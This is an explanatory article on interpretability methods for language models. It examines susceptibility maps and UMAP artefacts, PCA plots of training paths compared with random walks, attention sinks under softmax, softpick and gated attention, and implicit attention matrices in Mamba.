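Four maps, up to 32,400 steps apart, are too few to show whether changes were sudden or gradual, so Wang and colleagues also plotted each head's average susceptibility for each token type throughout training. These averages changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, although the main body of the map still looked mixed at step 9,000.

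### Tests of the induction pattern

Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the induction tokens moved to one side of the body, and the body became thicker. Wang and colleagues checked this without UMAP by applying PCA to the original susceptibilities. Among induction tokens, the share of the variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. In the earlier study, the attention scores that identify induction heads also rose mostly during this period.

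Wang and Murfet also retrained the model, changing how much tokens associated with induction counted in the training loss. They used the second component to pick out these tokens and trained four models at each setting. The last column gives the second component's share of the variance over all tokens, measured in one model per setting.

| Weight on these tokens | Induction heads | Second component |
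|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 (normal) | Typically one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and attended more strongly | 2.88% |
| 4 | Same, and often three of them | 2.16% |

The component's share falls when induction heads are missing but doesn't increase with the number of heads, so a thicker body on the map isn't evidence of more induction heads.

The experiment shows that these tokens matter for induction, but a simple search for repeated pairs might have selected much the same tokens without susceptibilities. Such a search could serve as a control and would take far less compute. Wang and Murfet estimate that computing the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

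The length of the intervention also seems to matter. Wang and Murfet kept the extra weight on throughout training. Lee, Smith and colleagues increased the weight only briefly, early in training, and this hindered induction heads instead of helping them.

### The spacing fin

The fin consists of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow a run of other spacing tokens. Tokens further out along the fin tend to follow longer runs, and some at the edge follow hundreds of spaces. Wang and colleagues confirmed the trend without using the map by averaging each head's susceptibility over tokens that follow at least n spacing tokens, for each n from 1 to 80.

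Wang and Murfet again tested the structure by changing the training data. In one version, they replaced each run of spaces with a single space. The retrained model's map no longer had a distinct fin, and the tokens that had formed it spread towards one end of the body. In another version, they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50 brackets. A new fin appeared, ordered by the number of brackets before each token. The average susceptibilities supported the first result, since the model trained without runs of spaces differed most from the original on spacing tokens.

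These tests show that runs of repeated tokens in the data produce the fin. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the model develops a way of counting spaces, but they don't know how it would work. The fin could instead reflect how predictable the next space is, because a long run of spaces makes another one more likely. Comparing tokens with the same loss that follow runs of different lengths would help separate the two explanations.

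All four training runs ended with a fin, but the spacing tokens formed a separate cluster in only the first two. The evidence is therefore stronger for the fin than for its separation and reattachment.

### What UMAP distorts

UMAP scales the distances around each point relative to that point's own neighbours. If the tokens in one group are 0.1 apart and those in another are 10 apart, the two groups can look equally dense on the map. t-SNE makes a similar adjustment. Both methods make the gaps between clusters unreliable, and both can break a continuous cloud into clumps if the number of neighbours is set too low. Separate runs can also rotate or mirror the same data, so a token's movement across the page from one checkpoint to the next may not reflect any change in the model.

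Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that didn't appear in every map. They also varied how tightly UMAP could pack the points, which made little difference. Comparing settings guards against artefacts of one setting but not those that all settings share. One could test for shared artefacts by running UMAP on random points with the same variances and correlations as the real data. Any fin or separate cluster in that map would come from the method.

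The body is long and thin because the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, 98.81% at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. This component corresponds to a token's average susceptibility across all the heads, so a token with a high value for one head usually has a high value for the others. The second component accounts for 2.62% at the end of training, so the cloud in the original data is about six times as long as it is wide ($\sqrt{95.19/2.62} \approx 6$). Part of this elongation may reflect how much a token's loss changes when any of the weights change, rather than anything specific to a head.

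The fin, by contrast, disappears when the first three principal components are plotted instead of the UMAP coordinates. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information separating it lies in the fourth and later components, which together hold only 1.6% of the variance. UMAP showed a structure that an ordinary PCA plot would have missed, but it also made a small part of the variation look like a major part of the model, so the size of a shape on such a map doesn't indicate its importance.

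### Susceptibilities in larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used UMAP only for illustration in a later study, *Towards Spectroscopy*. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and searched for clusters in the full data. They first subtracted each token's average across the heads, which would otherwise have dominated the distances. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with few links to the outside. They measured this by conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead out of it. Conductance is close to 1 for a random group and near 0 for an isolated one.

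They found 510 clusters. A token could fall into different clusters depending on its use, such as an asterisk used for multiplication or for formatting text. Different tokens with the same role could also share a cluster, such as the variables "h", "u" and "y" after a multiplication sign. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature found by another method in the larger Pythia-70M.

The clusters from Pythia-14M had conductance well below 1 in every larger model tested, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search in the larger models found only 241–358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest this may be because sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, or because those models respond to more patterns at once.

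*Structural Inference* (2025), which introduced susceptibilities, named sampling as the main limitation. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested sampling on Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the random changes used in sampling moved each weight by several times its own size, so the samples described models whose predictions differed from the trained model's. When they strengthened the pull towards the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions, the loss no longer meaningfully influenced the samples. They solved this by accepting only changes within a region where the predictions stay the same. They were estimating a related quantity, not susceptibilities, but both usually rely on the same kind of sampling.

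Susceptibilities can be useful in a large model without any map. *Patterning in Practice* applied them to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. This one tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers computed how each training example affected the losses on easy, normal and hard test questions, then reweighted the examples and trained again. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard questions, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, where style favours the better answer, so overall accuracy barely changed. This supports susceptibilities as a guide to training data, but it doesn't show whether maps of attention heads remain readable at that size.

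### Why a random walk looks like a training path

Researchers also plot a model's development as a path through its checkpoints, using PCA on the weights or, as Olsson and colleagues did, on the outputs. These paths are often smooth curves with a few turns, but a turn doesn't necessarily mark the start of a new stage.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that a random walk, which has no stages, gives the same kind of picture. Each step of the walk goes in a random direction, and in a space with far more dimensions than steps, these directions are almost at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points on the path is then proportional to the number of steps between them. This is true of every such walk, so they all have nearly the same shape.

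Points far apart in time are also far apart in space, so the direction of greatest variation, PCA's first component, separates the beginning of the walk from the end. The second separates the middle from both ends. The random detail of individual steps is spread over thousands of other directions and almost vanishes from the plot. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ is proportional to

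$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

which gives these coordinates for the first two components:

| Share of the walk completed | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Plotted against each other, they form a parabola. The path appears to change course halfway through, although nothing happened there.

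The share of variance explained is also misleading. In a long random walk that takes every step in a new direction, component $k$ accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second, so a plot of two components would capture 76%. Some researchers measure the path from its starting point instead of its average. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) uses this method and reports that one direction dominates the training of a transformer. By the same reasoning, the first component of a long random walk measured this way would account for $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, so a dominant direction in training is remarkable only if its share exceeds that figure.

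Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the path of its weights looked almost identical to a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share of the variance. Training moves the weights in a consistent direction, so it isn't just a random walk. But we would expect a smooth path with a turn whether or not the model develops in stages.

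Evidence for stages has to come from elsewhere. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) derived stages from the training equations of a simplified one-layer transformer. The equations predict that attention concentrates on frequent tokens, then spreads out again, in a repeating cycle. The researchers then observed this cycle in experiments on artificial data and ordinary text.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, started from a turn in a PCA plot. Their small transformers had to infer a linear rule from a few examples. When the training data contained a moderate number of rules, the model's path during training first bent towards a general method that works for any rule, then turned towards one that relies on the memorized rules. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that PCA can produce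 such turns by itself, but they trusted this one because the model's loss on new rules was lowest at about the same point and then rose. They also found that evenly spaced checkpoints gave considerably different curves from checkpoints concentrated early in training, even though the models were the same.

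## Softmax against softpick: two attention functions on the same texts

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE differ in so many ways that a difference in their attention patterns is hard to tie to one cause. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, made a more controlled comparison by training pairs of language models with the same architecture, data and training settings, changing only the function that turns attention scores into attention weights. One model in each pair used softmax, and the other used softpick, which they designed to get rid of attention sinks. The smaller models have 340 million parameters and 384 heads, and were trained on 52 billion tokens. The larger ones have 1.8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads, and were trained on 104 billion tokens.

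### From scores to weights

For a row of scores $x$, softpick gives token $i$ the weight

$$\mathrm{softpick}(x)_i = \frac{\max(e^{x_i}-1,\ 0)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j}-1|}$$

Softpick subtracts 1 from $e^x$, which gives a negative result for every negative score. The numerator replaces negative results with zero, but the denominator includes their absolute values. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, $e^x-1$ is 6.39, 0 and −0.63, so the first token gets a weight of 6.39/(6.39 + 0.63), or 0.91, and the other two get zero. The table compares softpick with softmax for these scores and for the same scores lowered by 3.

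| Scores | Softmax weights | Softpick weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.91, 0, 0 |
| −1, −3, −4 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0, 0, 0 |

Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If this makes every score negative, the softpick weights are all zero, so the head adds nothing for that token without needing a sink. AttentionViz adds one vector to every key, which leaves softmax attention unchanged but would change the weights in a softpick model.

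### The paired maps

Zuhri and colleagues ran the models on three short texts: the start of the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*, the opening of the film *Bee Movie*, and a playful profile of a pop idol. Each has only a few dozen words, so the maps need no pooling. Bright cells mark large weights.

In one softmax head, the first column is bright and the rest of the map is nearly dark. The softpick head in the same position is completely dark on the first text and attends to a few specific tokens in the other two. (This is head 4 of the 10th layer in the paper's text, but the figure cited there is labelled head 1 of layer 11 and head 2 of layer 21.) Some softpick heads still attend widely, but no softpick map has the bright stripe of a sink.

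A dark row means something different in each panel. In the softmax panel, the row sums to one, so its weight is either in a bright cell, usually at the left edge, or spread too thinly to see. In the softpick panel, the row may have no weight at all. Printing each row's sum beside the map or giving exact zeros their own colour would show the difference. The separate colour would also distinguish exact zeros from small weights and causally masked cells.

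Zuhri and colleagues point out that the colour bars cover a smaller range for softpick heads that attend to single tokens. A bright cell in one of these maps can therefore represent a much smaller weight than a bright cell in a softmax map.

Some of the contrast comes from the function alone, since the same scores produce different pictures in the table above. To separate this effect from what the models learned, one could apply softmax to the softpick model's scores and plot the result. A stripe would show that the model still scores the first token highly relative to the others. If there were no stripe, training must have produced different scores as well.

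### Counting sinks and zeros

Three texts and a few heads can't represent a whole model, so Zuhri and colleagues also measured the sink rate. This is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left[\alpha_1^{l,h} > \epsilon\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each, and $\alpha_1^{l,h}$ the average of the first column in one head's map. The bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The sink rates in the table come from 1,000 texts, and the other measurements from 10.

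| | Softmax 340M | Softpick 340M | Softmax 1.8B | Softpick 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink rate, threshold 0.3 | 63.41% | 0% | 14.96% | 0% |
| Sink rate, threshold 0.2 | 68.28% | 0% | 41.73% | 0% |
| Attention weights that are exactly zero | 4.53% | 99.34% | 4.28% | 95.63% |
| Kurtosis of activations | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |

The choice among these thresholds affects the result for softmax but not for softpick. More than a quarter of the heads in the larger softmax model average between 0.2 and 0.3. The larger model's sink rate is less than a quarter of the smaller one's at a threshold of 0.3, but more than half at 0.2.

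A fixed threshold also favours softpick, because its rows can sum to less than one. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 in a fifth of the rows and leaves the other rows empty. The first token's average weight is 0.18, so the head doesn't count as a sink, even though most of its attention goes to that token. Dividing each row by its sum and leaving out the empty rows would show whether softpick has such heads.

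Softmax produces exact zeros only when the computer rounds a tiny number down, whereas most softpick weights are exactly zero. A 50-token map has 1,275 cells on and below the diagonal. If 99.34% of them were zero, only about eight nonzero cells would be left for 50 rows, so most rows would have to be all zeros.

The massive activations also shrank. In the 340M models, activations ranged from −208 to 240 with softmax and from −45 to 36 with softpick. Softpick's extremes came from the last layer. A narrower range makes it easier to store a model with fewer bits per number. With one method of reducing the weights to 3 bits, the 340M softpick model correctly predicted the last word of 29.1% of passages in the LAMBADA test, compared with 23.7% for softmax. At 1.8B, softmax stayed ahead, with 40.7% compared with 36.8% for softpick.

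### Other ways to let a head do nothing

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that give a head an explicit alternative to a sink from methods that remove a cause of sinks, for instance by changing the softmax. Zuhri and colleagues trained 340M-parameter models with several of these methods for 10,000 steps, a tenth of a full run. One method, which OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use, adds $e^b$ to the softmax denominator, where the model learns $b$. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), this works like an artificial token with a value of zero.

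| Attention function | Change from softmax | Sink rate, threshold 0.3 | Exact zeros | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 34.89% | 0.16% | 271 |
| Rectified-only | Ignores negative scores | 25.60% | 60.70% | 312 |
| Softmax+1 | Adds 1 to the denominator | 16.36% | 0.12% | 84 |
| GPT-OSS sink | Adds a learned number to the denominator | 8.78% | 0.05% | 107 |
| Gated attention | Scales the head's output | 2.00% | 0.73% | 49 |
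| Softpick | As defined above | 0.00% | 92.74% | 59 |

Rectified-only attention has many exact zeros but still forms sinks, because its rows sum to one whenever any score is positive. Gated attention has few zeros and hardly any sinks. So sinks seem to depend less on whether a map is sparse than on whether a head can easily produce little or no output.

These models trained only briefly, so the order could change with a longer run. Softmax's sink rate rose from 35% at this stage to 63% at the end of the full run.

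### A cleaner map and a worse model

At 340M parameters, softpick's final training loss was within 0.004 of softmax's. At 1.8B, it was higher by 0.12, which means that the model gave the right token about 11% less probability on average. Benchmarks show the same change with size:

| | Softmax 340M | Softpick 340M | Softmax 1.8B | Softpick 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
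| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 67.0% | 66.6% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| SciQ, science questions | 83.2% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

The larger softpick model did worse than softmax on every benchmark, although it had no sinks and 96% of its attention weights were zero. A cleaner attention map therefore doesn't mean a better model. Zuhri and colleagues trained softpick with the settings used for softmax, so it might do better with settings tuned for it.

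They suggest two causes. One is underscoring, in which many irrelevant tokens reduce the weight of the relevant one. Suppose a token has a score of 2 and 100 others have a score of −1. Softmax gives the token a weight of 0.17, and softpick gives it 0.09. If the other scores fall to −10, the softmax weight rises to almost 1, but the softpick weight drops to 0.06, because each irrelevant token now adds nearly 1 to the denominator instead of 0.63. To compensate, the model has to raise the relevant token's score. A score of 10 would raise its softpick weight above 0.99.

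The other suggested cause is dead heads, which produce almost no output for at least 95% of tokens. At the end of training, 9% of the heads in the 340M softpick model were dead, and 21% in the 1.8B model. Their maps look very clean, but some of these heads matter. When Zuhri and colleagues removed them, the 340M model's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 37% to 19%, while the 1.8B model's barely changed. A head whose map is dark on three sample texts may be useless, or it may respond to something rare.

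In *Underscoring the Problem*, Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) explain why empty rows can slow learning. If every score in a row is negative, a small change to any of them still leaves all the weights at zero, so the row provides no training signal for its scores and the head can learn only from rows that aren't empty. They found empty rows in every layer of an untrained model, as one would expect. If each score is equally likely to be positive or negative, a token that can see $t$ tokens has an empty row with probability $2^{-t}$, which is one half for the first token.

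A brighter map can come from a model that works worse. When they removed the negative scores from the denominator in the 340M softpick model without retraining it, the highest weight in one map rose from 0.06 to 0.43. But the attention had scattered to the wrong tokens, and the model's success at finding a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler fell from 96.7% to zero.

Sood and colleagues trained smaller softpick models on the same kind of retrieval. At this length, the 130M model succeeded in 99.8% of trials and the 230M model in none. They consider this consistent with underscoring. But the 340M model also succeeds, so size alone can't explain the failure. They trained only one model of each size, so the failure may be specific to the 230M training run.

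*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a favourable result for softpick in larger models, but the formula it prints differs from that of Zuhri and colleagues. Of the 20 configurations compared, each with 1.2 billion parameters, the one called softpick came first, averaging 49.2% on 12 benchmarks over three runs, compared with 48.3% for the baseline. The printed formula is $\max(\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i - 1/n,\ 0)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, it gives weights of 0.51, 0 and 0, which stay the same if all the scores fall by 3. It produces an empty row only when all the scores are equal. If Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained this function, their result doesn't apply to the softpick of Zuhri and colleagues.

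Zhao and colleagues also show that loss can be a poor guide to performance. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, the loss rose by only 2.4% but average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points.

### Gated attention

In Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the Qwen team at Alibaba kept the softmax and changed what happens after it. They multiply each head's output by a gate with values between 0 and 1:

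$$\text{output}' = \text{output} \odot \sigma(xW)$$

Here $x$ is the attending token's vector, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate can scale a head's output to nearly zero when that output would not be useful.

The main comparison used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Adding a gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% on average across layers, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. The gated model also had lower perplexity and better benchmark scores, including 60.8% instead of 58.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding as many parameters through extra heads helped much less.

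From the maps before and after, one might conclude that the model improved because the sink disappeared. The other versions that Qiu and colleagues tested make this doubtful:

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one value per number | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one value per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
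| On the output, shared between heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate shared between heads leaves 30% of attention on the first token but achieves 85% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. The gate that can't close below 0.5 barely affects the sink but still achieves almost half of the best gate's improvement. So much of the benefit must come from something other than shrinking the sink. Qiu and colleagues point to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between the value and output matrices. With the gate on the value vectors, massive activations nearly disappear while a substantial sink remains.

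Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. On a long-context benchmark, two separate 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with the gate and one without, scored about the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the model with the gate scored 58.8 at that length and the one without it scored 31.7.

Gating also makes ordinary attention maps harder to read. Each row still sums to one, but the gate's average value was 0.116, so a row with bright cells may contribute almost nothing to the head's output. If the gate has one value per head, multiplying each row by it corrects the map. If it has a value for every number in the output, a better display would show the length of each token's contribution after gating.

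*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) separates the benefit of letting a head output nothing from the benefit of suppressing noise in the values it reads. Wang trained matched models with 10 to 350 million parameters, using three random seeds for each version. In the smallest models, almost all of the benefit of gating came from letting heads output nothing. By 350 million parameters, filtering noise helped about as much. A mechanism controlled by the query removed the sink, but a gate that depends only on the value vectors did not. This fits the Qwen table, because whether a head has anything useful to output depends on the attending token.

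The remaining stripes may also have a different function. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in vision transformers that look the same on an attention map. The first kind has value vectors close to zero and lets a head do nothing. The second has values of ordinary size and sends the same information to many tokens. Setting the values to zero made little difference for the first kind but changed the model's image representations for the second. Adding gates eliminated sinks of the first kind and increased the number of the second.

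### Layer 11, head 1 in two models

Zuhri and colleagues write that heads with strong sinks "become" selective or shut off with softpick. The paired panels show heads from two separately trained models, although "become" suggests one head before and after a change. The order of heads in a layer is as arbitrary as the order of its neurons, so nothing in training ties a role to a head number. Even identical starting weights wouldn't keep the heads aligned, because the two functions produce different training updates from the first step.

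Heads don't match one-to-one across training runs, even when the attention function is the same. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) trained a small two-layer model four times with different seeds. Two runs each produced two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two each produced one of each type. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads formed after about 1,000 steps across different seeds of the Pythia models, but in different places.

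A fairer comparison first matches heads by what they do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures. They compared each head's attention maps on 100 prompts with the maps of every head in the same layer of another copy, and kept the best match. In one eight-layer model, the average cosine similarity of these matches was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match, and longer prompts made matches worse. The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads did, so separately trained models may compute similar things with different heads.

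Attention sinks can make two heads look more alike than they are. If both heads give 0.9 of their attention to the first token, but one gives the rest to the second token and the other to the third, the cosine similarity of these rows is 0.99. Without the first token, it is zero. Sinks can also make a softmax head and a softpick head with the same role look different, if only one of them has a sink. Leaving out the first token helps with both problems, but cosine similarity is undefined for a softpick map that is all zeros.

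Behaviour scores also need care. Xu's selectivity score for induction heads divides attention to the target by the average attention elsewhere, and that average can be zero with softpick. Removing each head and measuring the effect on repeated text would work for both functions. One could then compare the strongest induction head in each model, even if their head numbers differ.

Plotting a histogram of first-token attention across all 384 heads in each model would show whether sinks are rarer overall with softpick. This comparison doesn't require choosing a threshold or assuming that any head in one model has a counterpart in the other.

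Neither approach can establish that a difference comes from the attention function rather than chance. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Rizwan, Salam and Uddin trained the same softmax model three times with different seeds. The models were tiny, with about a million parameters each. The first token received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of attention in the three runs. Adding a gate lowered the average from 31.6% to 26.1%, much less than the variation between seeds. If they had trained only one model of each kind, the gate could have appeared to remove the sink or to create one. The gates were still mostly open after the short training, with an average value of 0.686, so this doesn't contradict the Qwen result.

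Zuhri and colleagues trained each full-size model only once, but some of their results are more certain than others. Softpick's low sink rate is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was 0.02% or less in both full runs and the short one, even at the lower threshold. At 340M, the two functions differed in loss by 0.004, which is too small a gap to rank them from a single pair of runs. When Wang measured the effect of a learned sink like the one in GPT-OSS in models of about that size, the standard error was 0.008 even with three pairs of runs. The gap of 0.12 at 1.8B is probably too large to be due to chance.

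## Transformer against Mamba: comparing a model that has no attention matrix

The softmax and softpick models both compute attention matrices, so their maps show the same kind of quantity. Mamba, a language-model architecture that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, never computes an attention matrix. It reads a text from left to right and keeps a fixed-size running summary, called its state, instead of looking back at every earlier token. This saves memory. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* that a transformer with about a billion parameters has to store 256 MiB of keys and values for a text of 8,000 tokens, while a Mamba model of similar size stores 13.4 MiB. To compare the two models' maps, researchers have to reconstruct a matrix that Mamba itself doesn't use.

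### Unrolling the running state

A Mamba layer splits each token's vector into single numbers, called channels, and processes each channel separately. If $x_t$ is the channel's input at token $t$, $h_t$ its state and $y_t$ its output, then

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ sets how strongly the new token changes the state, and $C_t$ sets how the layer reads from it. All three depend on the current token.

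The state starts empty, so $h_1 = B_1x_1$ and $h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2$. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, continued this substitution to the end of the text and found that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = C_t\,(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1})\,B_s$$

The influence of token $s$ on token $t$ is therefore the strength with which $s$ wrote to the state, reduced by every decay since then, times the strength with which $t$ reads. Suppose the state is a single number, every token reads and writes with strength 1, and half of the state survives each step. The implicit attention matrix for three tokens is

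| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token 1** | 1 | | | 1 |
| **Token 2** | 0.5 | 1 | | 1.5 |
| **Token 3** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 |

For inputs of 4, 2 and 1, the running state is 4, then 4, then 3. The last row of the matrix gives the same answer, since 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3.

Mamba can also skip a token by leaving the state unchanged. If it skips token 2, the last row becomes 0.5, 0 and 1. The matrix therefore changes with the text, as an attention matrix does, whereas in earlier models of this family it was the same for every text. But the weights in a row aren't independent. If token 3 erases almost all of the state, the weights on tokens 1 and 2 stay near zero in every later row, while a softmax head could still attend to those tokens from any later position.

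### Signs, sums and the number of matrices

An implicit attention weight can be negative because the reading and writing strengths can be negative. The weights in a row also don't have to sum to one, so their total carries information, unlike the total of a softmax row.

The original Mamba also has far more matrices than a transformer, because it has one for each channel. Ali and colleagues cite a small vision Mamba with 384 channels per layer, where a comparable transformer has 3 heads. Mamba-2, which Bae and colleagues used, groups the channels into heads, and the channels in each head share a matrix. Their one-billion-parameter Mamba has 13 layers of 32 heads, or 416 matrices, and their transformer has 16 layers of 32, or 512. Averaging Mamba's matrices can make positive and negative weights cancel.

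### Two papers, two conclusions

Ali and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M on the first 64 tokens of passages from the LAMBADA test. They drew maps from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model and found them similar, with links between distant tokens appearing in the deeper layers of both.

Bae and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a Llama-style transformer and a Mamba-2 model on 60 billion tokens of the same web text, with the same tokenizer, then drew maps for 256 tokens from PG19, a collection of books. The transformer's early layers spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Mamba's maps showed a narrow bright diagonal, which means each token drew mainly on itself and the tokens just before it.

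Despite these maps, the two models had almost the same loss, 2.750 for the transformer and 2.758 for Mamba. Mamba gave the right token about 0.8% less probability on average. But it needed less computation per token, so with an equal compute budget it could train on 73 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.736.

The models did differ on tasks that require finding things in a long text. After fine-tuning, the transformer scored 20.6 on summarizing government reports and Mamba scored 13.1. On TriviaQA, a question-answering test, the transformer scored 51.9 and Mamba 36.5, but Mamba was slightly ahead on SQuAD, another question-answering test. These results are consistent with Mamba relying on nearby tokens, but they don't confirm what the maps seem to show about particular layers.

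### Dividing by the largest value in the row

Bae and colleagues' Mamba and transformer maps use different scales. For Mamba, they took absolute values and divided each row by its maximum. They don't describe doing this for the transformer, so its colours presumably show the ordinary attention weights. The table shows how different scales affect rows of four weights.

| Row | Raw weights | Absolute value, divided by maximum | Absolute value, divided by sum |
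|---|---|---|---|
| Even but faint | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Even softmax row | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Decay of one half | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.07, 0.13, 0.27, 0.53 |
| Opposite signs | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 |

A row of 0.001s has almost no effect on the output, yet dividing it by its maximum makes it fully bright. In the last row, two equal inputs would cancel exactly, but the scaled map shows two strong links.

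The mismatch could produce some of the reported contrast by itself. Suppose that in row 256 of a transformer map, the current token gets a weight of 0.02 and each of the other 255 tokens gets 0.0038. If 256 shades cover the range from 0 to 1, these weights get shades 5 and 1, so the row looks evenly dark. Dividing by the maximum changes the shades to 255 and 49, which gives a bright diagonal on a dim background. The same attention would look uniform with the transformer's scale and local with Mamba's.

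Mamba's diagonal can't be only an effect of the scaling, because a truly even row would be bright from end to end. Redrawing the transformer's early layers with Mamba's scale would settle how even they are, which is still uncertain.

Ali and colleagues also used different scales for their two models. They warn that some columns in their Mamba maps look active but actually have little activity.

Bae and colleagues took their implicit maps from *DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024), which normalised them differently to measure how far back Mamba's implicit attention reaches. *DeciMamba* divided the absolute values in each row by their sum, so that each row adds up to one like a softmax row, and used the results as weights to average the distance from the current token. For the 256th token, even attention gives an average distance of 127.5, and weights that halve with each step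 back give about 1. The measure works for both architectures and doesn't depend on a colour scale, but it ignores signs and the row's original magnitude.

With this measure, Ben-Kish and colleagues found that Mamba's layers differ a lot. In a version of Mamba-130M they had trained to find a passkey in 2,000 tokens, most layers were local, but layers 16 and 17 reached across the text. Layer 17's map was densely filled at 2,000 tokens, but at 16,000 its lower rows faded and the start of the text no longer reached the end. How local a Mamba map looks therefore depends on the layer and on how long the text is relative to the training texts. Bae and colleagues' maps cover 256 tokens, about a thirtieth of the length on which they trained the models.

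### The rest of the Mamba layer

The running state is only part of a Mamba layer. Before updating the state, the layer blends each token with the few tokens before it, in a step called a convolution. Afterwards, it multiplies the output by a gate, much like the one that Qiu and colleagues added to softmax attention. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, combined these steps into one matrix:

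$$H = G\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

$M$ is the convolution, $Z$ an activation function written as a multiplication, $\alpha$ the implicit attention from the state, and $G$ the gate. Mamba-2 adds a normalisation step at the end.

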